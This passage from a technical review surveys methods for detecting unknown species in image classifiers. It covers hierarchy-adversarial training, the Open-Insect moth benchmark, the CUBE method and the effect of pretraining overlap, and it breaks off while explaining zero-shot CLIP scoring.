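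This is consistent with the results of Lang and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of group labels only on known species. A species network relies on details that may be absent or misleading in a new species, so its probabilities can spread across several groups. That makes it worse at naming the group, but the uncertainty helps it detect that the species is new.

### Training for or against the hierarchy

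The features of an ordinary species classifier already reflect some of the taxonomy, since related species look alike. Lang and colleagues tried both strengthening and weakening this structure. They added one linear classifier per taxonomic level to the network, each predicting a label such as the genus or family from the same features. Let L₀ be the cross-entropy loss for species and L₁ to L_T the losses for the coarser levels. Hierarchy-supportive training minimises the sum of all the losses:

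L₀ + L₁ + … + L_T

Hierarchy-adversarial training rewards features from which the species is easy to predict and the coarser groups are hard to predict:

L₀ − λ (L₁ + … + L_T)

The positive number λ controls the strength of this second aim. Lang and colleagues reason that the network is less likely to mistake a new bird for a familiar one if it relies on features specific to one species instead of features that a whole genus shares.

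Simply minimising the adversarial loss would not work. The genus classifier could increase its own loss by systematically giving wrong answers, and the features would not have to change. The coarser classifiers therefore try to predict their labels as well as they can, while the rest of the network learns features that make this difficult:

min over features and species classifier, max over coarser classifiers: L₀ − λ (L₁ + … + L_T)

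A gradient reversal layer does both in one training step. Training works backwards through the network, computing gradients that show how to change each part to reduce the loss. The coarser classifiers use their gradients as usual. The layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the part of the network that produces the features, so that part changes in the direction that makes the groups harder to predict. The value of λ rises gradually from zero to a chosen maximum, α.

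The results below are for 1 hop, averaged over five single networks with MLS. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is closely related to average precision. Here it measures how free of unknown images a list of the most familiar-looking images is. Lang and colleagues use equal numbers of known and unknown images, so a random ranking scores 50%.

| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: AUROC | Birds: AUPR | Insects: accuracy | Insects: AUROC | Insects: AUPR |
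|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 82.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Hierarchy-supportive | 66.6% | 69.3% | 65.9% | 82.3% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Hierarchy-adversarial (α = 0.25) | 67.6% | 69.9% | 69.1% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 75.9% |

Adversarial training improves AUROC by 1.9 points on birds and 1.3 points on insects, with almost no change in accuracy. But supportive training, which has the opposite effect on the features, also improves AUROC, by 1.3 points on both. Based on AUROC alone, the benefit might come from adding taxonomic labels in any form rather than from weakening the hierarchy.

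The evidence for the adversarial method is stronger when measured by AUPR, which the method raises by 4.3 points on birds, compared with 1.1 for supportive training. AUPR is more sensitive than AUROC to unknown images near the top of the list, which are the confident mistakes that the method is meant to prevent.

The features also changed as intended. Lang and colleagues measured the distance between the average features of each new bird species and those of the known species. Adversarial training moved new species away from known species in the same genus, while supportive training moved them closer to those species and farther from less related birds.

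The effect on the eight confident mistakes is less convincing. Adversarial training lowered confidence on all eight, but three stayed above 90%. Lang and colleagues picked these photographs because the ordinary network gave them high scores, so almost any other network would probably be less confident on them. Supportive training lowered confidence on seven of the eight.

The benefits of adversarial training also depend on the score. With five networks at 1 hop, it raises the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 64.1% to 67.8% on birds and from 72.6% to 76.4% on insects, but it lowers the disagreement AUROC by about one point on birds and almost three on insects. Combining five ordinary networks is a simple alternative. With MLS on birds, they reach 70.1%, about the same as a single adversarial network (69.9%), while five adversarial networks reach 72.7%.

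At larger distances, adversarial training consistently makes detection worse, while supportive training can improve it. This makes sense if features that all birds share help to show that a frog is not a bird. Like several methods on the aircraft splits, adversarial training improves detection of near unknowns but worsens detection of far ones. A field survey that expects new species within familiar genera would benefit from it, but a public app that has to reject pictures of pets and houseplants might not.

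### Accuracy and detection can move in opposite directions

Lang and colleagues also varied α on birds. As they increased it from zero, detection at 1 hop improved while accuracy on the known species fell, contrary to the positive correlation between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues had reported. Beyond a certain point, detection got worse too, probably because the network could no longer tell the known species apart.

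At α = 0.25, detection improves and accuracy stays the same. Lang and colleagues suggest choosing a small α that preserves accuracy on validation images, which requires no examples of unknown species.

A much larger comparison also finds no simple link between accuracy and detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting detection. The pattern was the same for far unknowns and for near ones, which included the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

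Many of the less accurate networks had been trained on images altered to fool them, which is also called adversarial training. The rising part of the curve may reflect this training more than accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues argue that, in the most accurate networks, strong regularisation such as Mixup compresses the features and brings the logits of known and unknown images closer together. But Mixup improved detection of held-out birds, cars and aircraft in the SpHOR experiments. Whether it helps seems to depend on the dataset, the rest of the training and the detection score.

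The choice of score also determines how much classification errors matter. Krumpl and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for known images that the classifiers named correctly and incorrectly:

| Detector | Correctly named images | Incorrectly named images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers, detects unknowns equally well in both cases. Higher accuracy should therefore help MSP but not GRAM.

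An experiment from *ICONIC-444* (2026) also supports a link between accuracy and detection performance, since reducing the amount of training data lowered both. Detection declined more steeply for near and far unknowns than for extreme ones, which have little in common with the known classes. A network trained on too few examples is bad at both classification and detection, so more data should help with both. The exceptions arise from changing the training objective or the regularisation of a network that is already reasonably good.

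### Naming the group of an unknown species

A bird app that can't name the species in a photograph could still report that the bird is an unfamiliar species of duck. This task is called hierarchical open-set classification, and ProHOC was designed for it. ProHOC combines the outputs of its networks for the different taxonomic levels into a probability for each species and each group. If the family network gives one family a high probability but the species network gives no species a high probability, the most likely answer is an unknown species of that family.

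On iNaturalist19, ProHOC chose exactly the right group for 35.6% of unknown images. Its answers were on average 1.1 steps from the correct place in the taxonomy, compared with 2.2 steps for a classifier that always names a species. But accuracy on known species dropped from 72.4% to 57.7%, because ProHOC often gave only the group for these too.

Distance from the known classes matters here too. On aircraft, ProHOC found the right manufacturer or family for 22.7% of unknown variants, but for three unrelated datasets it correctly placed between 78% and 94% of images outside the taxonomy. The first task is harder because there are many wrong places to put an unknown aircraft, while an unrelated object only has to be kept out of the taxonomy.

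*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) shows how the familiarity trap can get worse during training. The paper's method, SemiHOC, learns from a few labelled photographs of each known species and a large unlabelled collection that also contains unknown species. The network assigns labels to the unlabelled photographs and trains on the labels it is confident about. For unknown species, most of the correct labels appear early. Later, the network assigns increasingly specific labels, so a bird it had correctly placed in a family may end up in the wrong genus or species, and training on such mistakes reinforces them.

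SemiHOC limits this by adding no new labels for a group after the initial wave of assignments. It also uses labels that place a photograph within a branch of the taxonomy without specifying whether its species is known. This is necessary because confidence does not reliably indicate accuracy for unknown species. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the network predicted a known species, but not when it predicted a group.

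Wallin and colleagues tested SemiHOC on iNat2021 birds, using their own random split and ten labelled photographs per known species. The average error on unknown species fell from 1.00 to 0.82 steps. With perfect branch labels for all unlabelled photographs, it would have been 0.53. The same unknown species appeared in both the unlabelled training data and the test, so these results are weak evidence of how the method handles species the network has never seen.

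### Where taxonomy and appearance disagree

Taxonomic distance is only a proxy for visual distance. Swifts and swallows belong to different orders but look alike because both catch insects in flight. If a benchmark held out the order that contains swifts and hummingbirds but kept swallows among the known birds, the swifts would count as 4 hops away but would still be easy to confuse with swallows. Conversely, the male and female of a single species can look less alike than two related species. The drop from 6 to 7 hops suggests that backgrounds can also cause a mismatch between taxonomic and visual distance.

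The score at each distance is therefore an average over easy and difficult species. Scores generally rise from 1 to 6 hops, so taxonomic distance is a reasonable measure of difficulty for birds and insects, but it doesn't predict how hard a particular species will be to detect. ProHOC and SemiHOC also depend on related species looking alike, because no classifier can place a new species in its family if the members of that family have no visible features in common.

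Lang and colleagues tested only birds and insects, so it is unclear whether their findings apply to food, art or medical images. Many subjects have no taxonomy of comparable quality. Lang and colleagues consider the ImageNet hierarchy unsuitable because its levels are a poor measure of how specific a category is and its branches vary in depth. In its present form, hierarchy-adversarial training also needs a high-quality taxonomy. Using it with visual attributes like those in CUB would require reformulating the loss to penalise similarity instead of shared groups.

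## Species a field survey would meet: the Open-Insect benchmark

In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) choose unknown species according to where the species live. Choosing held-out classes at random, by attribute or by taxonomy can produce classes that a classifier would rarely encounter in use. The benchmark imitates a camera survey of moths and includes photographs of species that are probably new to science.

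### Why a moth camera needs to recognise unknown species

Insect camera traps attract insects with ultraviolet light and photograph them automatically. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (Jain, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) explains that almost every picture contains insects, often hundreds, and that a classifier has to consider thousands of species at any one site. Moths are a good subject because they come readily to the light and experts can often identify the species from a photograph, which is not true of some other insects.

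Specialists draw up a checklist of the moths in a region, and the classifier learns those species. Chen and colleagues give three reasons why such lists are incomplete. More than 80% of insect species have no scientific description yet. Many described species lack training data, since only 65% of the roughly two million described species of all organisms have a record in GBIF, a global database of biodiversity observations. A regional checklist also leaves out well-documented species that nobody expects there. Jain and colleagues found 16 such species in trap images from five countries.

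Climate change is shifting the ranges of moths, some of which are agricultural pests. A classifier without a detector would record moths new to an area under the names of local species. To detect these newcomers, Chen and Rolnick (2023), in *Understanding Insect Range Shifts with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how far each image lay from the known species in five layers of a network, then trained a second classifier to combine the distances. In a preliminary test on British and Danish moths, AUROC was between 91% and 94%, but the second classifier was trained on examples of other unknown moths. A simpler version of the distance score reaches an AUROC of only 72% on local moths from Western Europe in Open-Insect.

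### Local moths, non-local moths and non-moths

Open-Insect covers three regions, each with its own classifier. The photographs come from GBIF, which collects them from citizen-science platforms and museums. Chen and colleagues test every classifier on three kinds of unknowns:

- **Local moths** stand in for species that live in the region but have never been documented. Chen and colleagues extend each region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude, then take every moth recorded in the larger area that is not a known class. The extension is smaller from north to south because species change faster in that direction.
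- **Non-local moths** stand in for introduced species. They are 4,662 species that occur in Australia, which is far from all three regions.
- **Non-moths** are 35,000 photographs of other insects and some arachnids.

Non-moths are a realistic part of the test. In the trap images of Jain and colleagues, 70% of the insects were not moths, and almost a third of the insects that an automatic filter labelled as moths were actually other insects.

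| | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species | 2,497 | 2,603 | 636 |
| Training images | 870,336 | 1,177,125 | 72,188 |
| Training images per known species | 349 | 452 | 114 |
| Local unknown species | 617 | 458 | 1,724 |

Central America represents regions with many species and little data. Its local unknowns outnumber the known species by almost three to one.

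### Are local unknowns closer to the known species?

Chen and colleagues expected local moths to be the hardest to detect because they should be the closest relatives of the known ones. The hop distances confirm that they are. This table shows the share of unknown species at 1 hop (in the same genus as a known species):

| | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
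| Local moths | 75% | 71% | 45% |
| Non-local moths | 12% | 17% | 3% |

Local moths are also harder to detect than non-local ones in every region. In North America, for example, MSP has an AUROC of 86.7% on local moths and 93.6% on non-local ones.

Chen and colleagues do not report scores by hop distance, but we can roughly calculate what their explanation implies. AUROC is an average over the unknown images. For North America, 58% of the local unknown images and 12% of the non-local ones show a moth from a known genus. Suppose the difficulty of detecting a moth depends only on whether its genus is known. The two MSP scores then imply an AUROC of about 80% for known genera and 95% for the rest. The same calculation for Western Europe gives 78% and 97%. These figures are plausible, since Lang and colleagues measured 75% to 78% for insects at 1 hop, though with a different score.

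Central America does not fit this pattern. The calculation gives 85% for known genera and 88% for the rest, so sharing a genus with a known species would hardly matter. Non-local moths are taxonomically more distant there than in the other regions, with 27% in a family that has no known species, yet MSP reaches only 88.0% on them. The small training set is a likely cause, since a network trained on about a hundred images per species may not have learned enough detail to recognise even fairly distant moths as new.

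### The comparison of 38 methods

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights for each region and compared three families of methods. Twenty-six are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from a trained classifier. Six change the training but use only known species, and the other six also train on outliers, which here are photographs of other moths. The table gives AUROC for local moths, non-local moths and non-moths, in that order.

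| Method | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.7 / 93.6 / 94.3 | 86.0 / 93.2 / 94.5 | 86.7 / 88.0 / 89.0 |
| MLS | 73.8 / 79.4 / 91.4 | 70.7 / 77.2 / 89.3 | 86.5 / 87.9 / 91.6 |
| Energy score | 72.8 / 78.2 / 91.0 | 69.7 / 76.0 / 88.8 | 85.3 / 86.7 / 91.8 |
| ViM | 72.5 / 78.0 / 83.4 | 68.6 / 76.3 / 80.5 | 83.3 / 84.8 / 92.5 |
| ARPL | 82.1 / 87.5 / 93.6 | 81.4 / 86.2 / 93.2 | 85.8 / 87.3 / 89.8 |
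| LogitNorm | 80.6 / 87.3 / 95.3 | 80.8 / 87.7 / 95.6 | 87.6 / 89.5 / 90.5 |
| OE | 79.8 / 86.3 / 90.1 | 75.4 / 84.6 / 89.6 | 89.5 / 94.0 / 92.1 |
| MixOE | 86.2 / 92.5 / 94.4 | 85.2 / 91.9 / 94.1 | 86.2 / 87.9 / 90.1 |
| EnergyOE | 87.4 / 95.1 / 92.5 | 84.6 / 94.8 / 89.5 | 90.0 / 93.8 / 91.2 |

LogitNorm, the only new name here, trains the network with logit vectors scaled to a constant length.

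In the two regions with plenty of data, MSP and its close variants are the best post-hoc methods for both local and non-local moths. Changing the training without adding outliers does not help with moths in those regions, although it can slightly improve the detection of non-moths. In Central America, LogitNorm is about one point better than MSP on both kinds of moths, and some methods that train with outliers gain more.

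In Central America, the ranking of four post-hoc scores on local moths is MSP, MLS, energy and ViM, and the ranking on non-moths is the reverse. This repeats a result from the aircraft splits. In the other two regions, however, MSP is the best of the four on all three kinds of unknowns.

MLS trails MSP by 13 points on local moths in North America and by 15 in Western Europe, whereas the two differed by less than a point in most of the SmoothOperator results on hard splits. One possible reason is that these two regions have many similar known species. When a new moth resembles five known species, the model can give all five a high logit, which lowers MSP but not MLS. This would also explain why the gap almost disappears in Central America, which has a quarter as many known species, but nobody has tested this explanation.

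According to Chen and colleagues, newer detectors beat MSP mostly on coarse-grained tests, such as those that use an ImageNet classifier with iNaturalist photographs as unknowns. This advantage does not carry over to moths that differ from known species in a few wing markings.

MSP is also stable and takes little compute. Its AUROC varied by less than a point over three training runs, while the nearest-neighbour method's AUROC on North American non-moths was 95.8%, 20.4% and 94.8%. In the second run, most non-moths scored as more familiar than known moths. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025), the first version of the paper, reported only the first of these runs, which made nearest-neighbour look like the best post-hoc choice for non-moths in that region. The methods that change the training still have only one run each, so small differences between them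 mean little.

#### Moths or backgrounds?

A detector could also score well by reacting to backgrounds, as Ahmed and Courville warned. Chen and colleagues tested this on 859 images of known species and 1,433 of local unknowns from Central America. They used software to outline each moth, then covered either the moth or everything around it.

| Image | Classification accuracy | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
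| Original | 71.0% | 80.0% |
| Moth covered | 1.6% | 46.6% |
| Background covered | 64.1% | 76.0% |

Images showing only the background and the moth's silhouette are useless for detection. Covering the background lowers the detection score by four points, perhaps because the software often missed legs and antennae and covered them too. These results are good evidence that MSP depends on the moths themselves, at least for local unknowns in this region.

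### Training on related moths

Unrelated outliers did little to improve detection of near unknowns on the aircraft and bird splits. Open-Insect provides outliers from the same general category as the unknowns, namely moths from other places. Chen and colleagues selected 8,000 of these outlier species for North America, 8,000 for Western Europe and 4,000 for Central America, with 20 images per species.

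None of the auxiliary species is a known class or a test unknown. Chen and colleagues also exclude every genus that occurs among the unknowns but not among the known species, because a network could learn to reject the whole genus and get credit for detecting its test species. In a North American example from the first version of their paper, the genus *Abagrotis* has both known and unknown species, so other *Abagrotis* moths may serve as outliers. All other species of *Xystopeplus*, also North American, are excluded because that genus occurs only among the unknowns.

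The outliers can therefore be very closely related to the test species. An unknown species that shares a genus with a known species may also share it with an auxiliary one. This could be true of up to 75% of local unknowns in North America and 45% in Central America. Unknowns from new genera can still have auxiliary relatives in the same family.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this closeness matters by training EnergyOE for Central America with two different sets of outliers. The first row below shows the ordinary network's energy score for comparison.

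| Outliers | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| TinyImageNet (unrelated objects) | 85.3% | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Related moths | 90.1% | 93.7% | 91.3% |

Using unrelated images as outliers improves detection of non-moths but not of unknown local moths. Using related moths raises AUROC by about five points on local unknowns and seven on non-local ones, but does not help with non-moths. Outliers thus seem to help mainly with unknowns that resemble them. A survey that must reject both new moths and stray beetles might benefit from using both kinds of outliers, though Chen and colleagues did not test a mixture.

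The benefit of training with related moths as outliers depends on the region. On local moths, the best method with outliers beats the best post-hoc method by 3.3 points in Central America and 0.6 in North America, but not in Western Europe. In the two larger regions, OE lowers AUROC on local moths by 7 and 11 points and accuracy by more than 4 points. OE trains the network to give every known species equal probability on outlier moths that may look almost identical to known ones, which probably lowers its confidence on the known ones too.

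Chen and colleagues propose two alternatives that avoid this demand. Both add a second classification layer during training that shares the features of the first. In NovelBranch, this layer has a single extra class for all auxiliary moths, and in Extended, it has an extra class for each auxiliary species. The detector score still comes from the original layer, which is never trained to give auxiliary moths low confidence, so accuracy stays at the level of the ordinary network.

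NovelBranch has an AUROC of 87.8% on local moths in Central America when training starts from random weights, and 92.1% when it starts from ImageNet weights. The best post-hoc method has an AUROC of 89.0% when it also starts from ImageNet weights. In further tests with NovelBranch that fixed the total at 80,000 images, AUROC on local moths rose as those images covered more species.

### CUBE: a boundary around each known species

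In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same auxiliary moths in a more targeted way. They argue that a new moth typically resembles only a few known species, so a detector should learn a boundary around each of those species instead of a single boundary around all known moths.

For every known species, CUBE keeps several reference points in feature space, which are running averages of its training images. When training reaches an auxiliary moth u, CUBE finds the set N(u) of known species whose reference points are most similar to it. One part of the loss lowers the total probability of these species:

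−log(1 − Σ p_c), summed over the species c in N(u)

The loss is −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.30 if two nearby species get probabilities of 60% and 30%, but only 0.16 if they get 10% and 5%. CUBE gives this term more weight when the auxiliary moth is very similar to a known species. Unlike OE, the loss does not require equal probabilities for all known species.

Each known species c also gets a second output, the exit logit e_c, alongside its ordinary logit z_c. The two together give the probability that an image is an unknown lookalike of that species:

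π_c = exp(e_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(e_c))

When z_c = 5, this is 12% for e_c = 3 and 88% for e_c = 7. Training pushes the exit of an image's own species towards 0 for known images, and the exits of the nearest known species towards 1 for auxiliary images. CUBE also blends the features of known and auxiliary images and sets intermediate targets for the blends, much as MixOE does with pixels.

After training, CUBE stores the average features of each auxiliary species. It treats a test image as more likely to be out-of-distribution if the image's features are closer to one of these averages than to its predicted species. The final score combines this comparison with the exit probabilities, the classifier's confidence and a check by BioCLIP, a separate model that compares images with species, genus and family names. The CUBE-E variant also uses the photograph's coordinates to penalise species that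 normally occur elsewhere.

#### Where the 98.4% comes from

Tan and colleagues report that CUBE-E reaches a mean AUROC of 98.4% and an accuracy of 95.2% for Central America. The mean AUROC does not show performance on the harder task separately. All methods in this table use a ConvNeXt-T network with 224-pixel images. FDBD is a post-hoc method that measures how close an image lies to the boundaries between known classes.

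| Method | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDBD | 92.7% | 94.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| MixOE | 95.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Extended | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 95.2% |

Location adds 0.2 points on local moths and 1.0 on non-local ones. The second gain is partly due to the test design, because the non-local species all occur in Australia and the coordinates of their photographs often show that they are non-local. If a camera in Panama photographed an introduced Australian moth, the coordinates would look normal. Plain CUBE is therefore a better guide to what a survey could expect.

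Most of the improvement over the original Open-Insect results comes from the network. MixOE's AUROC on local moths rose from 86.2% with the ResNet-50 and 126-pixel images to 95.0% in the new set-up, whereas CUBE leads the strongest competitor on local moths by 0.8 points. Even with the better network, ASCOOD reaches only 83.3% on local moths, although it did best in Regmi's own comparison on aircraft and cars.

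#### How much depends on the auxiliary moths

Tan and colleagues also added the components one at a time:

| Components | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Lower probability for species near auxiliary moths | 94.9% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Exit logits and blended features | 95.6% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Separate groups for auxiliary species | 95.7% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
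| Stored auxiliary species | 95.9% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| BioCLIP check in the score | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.2% |

The network reaches 92.9% on local unknowns without auxiliary moths. Adding them raises this by three points, which removes about two fifths of the remaining ranking errors. Two of the three points come from the first and simplest component. BioCLIP was trained on some of the local test species, but this hardly matters for the result on local moths, because the BioCLIP check does not improve it.

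The evidence for treating each known species separately is modest. The exit logits and blended features add 0.7 points on local moths, but giving the exit probabilities zero weight in the final score leaves the mean AUROC unchanged at 97.9%. Any benefit must therefore come from how these components shape the features during training. Changing the number of neighbouring species that each auxiliary moth affects from 1 to 10 also made no difference to the average results.

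Tan and colleagues did not train CUBE with unrelated outliers, but the EnergyOE experiment suggests that most of the three-point gain on local moths would disappear if they had. For a group of insects with few documented relatives, 92.9% is a safer estimate than 95.8%, and even 92.9% requires enough images of known species to train an equally good network.

### Species that are probably new to science

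All the local unknowns so far are documented species that stand in for undiscovered ones. For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues collected 197 images of 133 unknown moth species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Both versions of the paper list 59 of these species as probably new to science, although a table caption in the final version gives 57. Taxonomists have not yet formally described these probable new species, but their DNA barcodes, short stretches of DNA used to identify species, differ from the closest match in a reference database by more than 1.5%, a common threshold for separate species.

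The island's 74 documented unknown species also provide a check on the choice of stand-ins. Chen and colleagues' worldwide list of moths with photographs included 25 of them, and 19 of those 25 (76%) were already among the local unknowns for Central America.

In the first version, Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the local unknowns from Central America, then applied it to the island images. They reported results for all unknown species and for the 59 probably new ones. The percentages match whole numbers of images if 117 images show probably new species and 80 show documented ones, which makes it possible to work out the last column:

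| Detector | Probably new species caught | Documented unknown species caught |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, adjusted for class frequency | 98% | 96% |
| LogitNorm | 98% | 91% |
| EnergyOE | 94% | 85% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, ImageNet weights | 97% | 86% |
| LogitNorm, ImageNet weights | 99% | 91% |
| NovelBranch, ImageNet weights | 98% | 91% |

All six detectors flagged the probably new species about as often as the artificially held-out ones, or slightly more often. They also flagged the probably new species more often than documented species from the same island. In a different test, *TerraIncognita* (2025) reports discovery accuracies of 55% to 88% for multimodal models on novel insects.

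The strict threshold behind these catch rates also flags many known moths. Precision was 83% to 88%, but 133 of the 160 species in the test were unknown, so even flagging images at random would usually have been right. In the final version, Chen and colleagues allow at most 5% of known images to be flagged. Post-hoc methods with a high AUROC on local moths also tend to catch more of the island moths at this threshold.

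Tan and colleagues provide a direct comparison, though they do not separate the probably new species from the rest:

| Detector | AUROC, local moths | AUROC, island moths | Average precision, island moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDBD | 92.7% | 94.4% | 19.0% |
| NovelBranch | 94.0% | 94.3% | 24.5% |
| MixOE | 95.0% | 95.0% | 32.1% |
| Extended | 95.0% | 95.5% | 34.4% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 96.1% | 38.8% |
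| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% |

Scores on island moths are close to those on held-out moths, and the methods rank similarly. CUBE-E falls behind plain CUBE, perhaps because location helps less when all the unknowns come from one place in the region. Average precision is much lower than AUROC because unknowns are rare in this test. The known images appear to be the 18,163 ordinary test photographs for Central America, which would make about 1% of the images unknown. A taxonomist working down CUBE's list of suspicious moths would therefore see many known species.

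If the known images do come from GBIF, differences in photography could make the island moths easier or harder to detect. The sample is also small, at 197 images. Tan and colleagues found CUBE's lead statistically significant over five training runs, but all five used the same images, so the test does not show that the lead would hold for other moths.

Images from real traps would be even harder, because Open-Insect contains only high-resolution images. A ResNet-50 that Jain and colleagues trained on North American moths correctly classified 89% of curated photographs but only 72% of trap images of the same species.

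Basset, Lamarre and colleagues (2025), in *The magnitude of cryptic insect diversity in one tropical rainforest*, studied 2,006 insect species on Barro Colorado Island and found that about one in ten is externally identical to a sister species and differs only in its DNA barcode. If one of the two is a known class, a detector that works from photographs has no basis for flagging the other as new.

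## When the model may already have seen the held-out classes

Holding a bird species out of a classifier's training set does not guarantee that the network has never seen it. Most networks start from weights pretrained on a large, general photo collection, and some methods also train on a set of outlier images. If either set includes the held-out species, the detector's task may be easier than it looks.

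### Overlap in pretraining and outlier data

Zhang and colleagues criticise a 2019 method by Perera and Patel for training on outliers that overlapped with the test classes. The method used ImageNet as a labelled set of outliers and was tested on detecting held-out classes from CUB and Stanford Dogs. ImageNet contains many birds and dogs, which Zhang and colleagues say made detection arguably trivial. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that a developer has labelled outliers.

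The main benchmarks deal with overlap in different ways:

| Benchmark | Starting weights | Outlier images | What the network may have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits of Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, with labels | WebVision, minus 491,000 related images | ImageNet's birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark (birds, aircraft, cars) | Places, a scene collection, without labels | None | Birds and vehicles that happen to appear in scenes |
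| iNat2021-OSR | Random | None | Nothing |
| Open-Insect | Random in the main comparison | Moths, but no test species | Relatives of the test species |

Zhang and colleagues' outlier filter only partly solves the problem, because the ImageNet weights still come from training on all 1,000 categories. A bird classifier that starts from these weights has already learned to tell some bird species apart and to recognise the cars and aircraft that serve as its coarse-grained unknowns. Lang and colleagues avoided this by training from scratch.

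Overlap becomes harder to avoid as training collections grow. Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) left BioCLIP 2, a species-recognition model, out of their comparison of models on bird identification in *RealBirdID* because the model's training set overlapped with 57% of their identifiable photographs.

An image labelled as unknown can also show one of the classifier's known classes. *COSTARR* (2025) reports such images in Places and SUN, two scene collections that often serve as far unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. The paper examines the images responsible for the difference in score between two detectors. In Places, all of these images closely resembled ImageNet training photographs of the class that the network had predicted. A detector that correctly accepts such an image as known loses points.

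### How much exposure changes the score

The most direct test would be to pretrain one network with the held-out classes and another without them, using the same number of images. Nobody appears to have done this for a bird or aircraft split, but two experiments on other subjects come close.

*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares two ResNet-50 networks on Office31, a dataset of office objects, one pretrained on all of ImageNet and the other on ImageNet without the unseen classes, such as desks. The results differed only marginally. *OpenPatch* (2023) describes a similar test with 3D objects, where removing all related classes from the pretraining data slightly lowered detection scores. In both experiments, the network pretrained without those classes also had less pretraining data, so the effect of exposure alone may be even smaller.

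These results may not carry over to fine-grained classes. A network can distinguish a desk from a stapler by general shape even if it was never trained on desks. But distinguishing two warbler species depends on small details, which the network may learn only if its pretraining data includes similar warblers.

Comparing pretrained and untrained networks can't answer the question either, because pretraining improves the features in general. ImageNet weights helped even in Chen and colleagues' moth experiments, although none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is a moth.

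#### Exposure can also make detection worse

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested how well pretrained networks detect unknowns that resemble their pretraining data. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet in different ways, kept the features fixed and trained only a new last layer on a small dataset such as CIFAR-10. The unknowns were either ImageNet test images from classes outside the small dataset or low-resolution images unlike anything in ImageNet.

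The table gives AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The method in the first row uses ImageNet's labels for pretraining, while the other three learn from the images alone.

| Pretraining | Accuracy | Scenes unlike ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet images, MSP | ImageNet images, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.7% | 90.3% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| BYOL | 92.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 100.0% |
| SwAV | 91.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 100.0% |
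| MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 100.0% |

The four networks have similar accuracy and do about equally well on the unfamiliar scenes, but their scores on ImageNet images differ by up to 26 points. BYOL and SwAV are more accurate than the network trained with labels but worse at detection, which is further evidence against a simple link between accuracy and detection.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method arranges the features. Pretraining with labels pulls images of a class together, so an ImageNet class that the new classifier doesn't know forms a compact group away from the known classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the images of that class scattered, with some among the known classes. By this reasoning, ImageNet weights should make a held-out bird easier to detect if ImageNet has a category for its species.

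The perfect nearest-neighbour scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and blurred when enlarged, so a detector could recognise ImageNet photographs by their sharpness. Caltech-101 is a fairer test because it consists of ordinary photographs, and using the nearest-neighbour score there raised MoCo v2's AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4%. These experiments kept the pretrained features fixed, whereas the bird and aircraft benchmarks involve retraining the whole network, which may weaken the effect.

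Changing the pretraining can change which detector looks best. On ImageNet images, Miyai and colleagues found that the energy score beat MSP by three points with the labelled weights but lost to it by seven points with MoCo v2. Their results suggest that detectors don't benefit equally from overlap, contrary to the common argument, made in *OpenPatch*, that overlap doesn't matter when all methods start from the same weights because they share any unfair advantage.

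### Matching images to a list of names

The question of exposure changes with CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP can classify birds without any training on a bird dataset, which is why researchers call this approach zero-shot. It works as follows:

1. The user writes a phrase for each known class, such as "a photo of a blue jay", and CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector.
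2. CLIP's image encoder turns the test image into a vector of the same length.
3. The cosine of the angle between the image vector and the vector for class i gives a similarity sᵢ. The class with the highest similarity is the prediction.
4. A detector computes a score from the similarities and rejects images below a threshold.

The highest similarity can itself be the score, like MLS for an ordinary classifier. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies a softmax first, like MSP:

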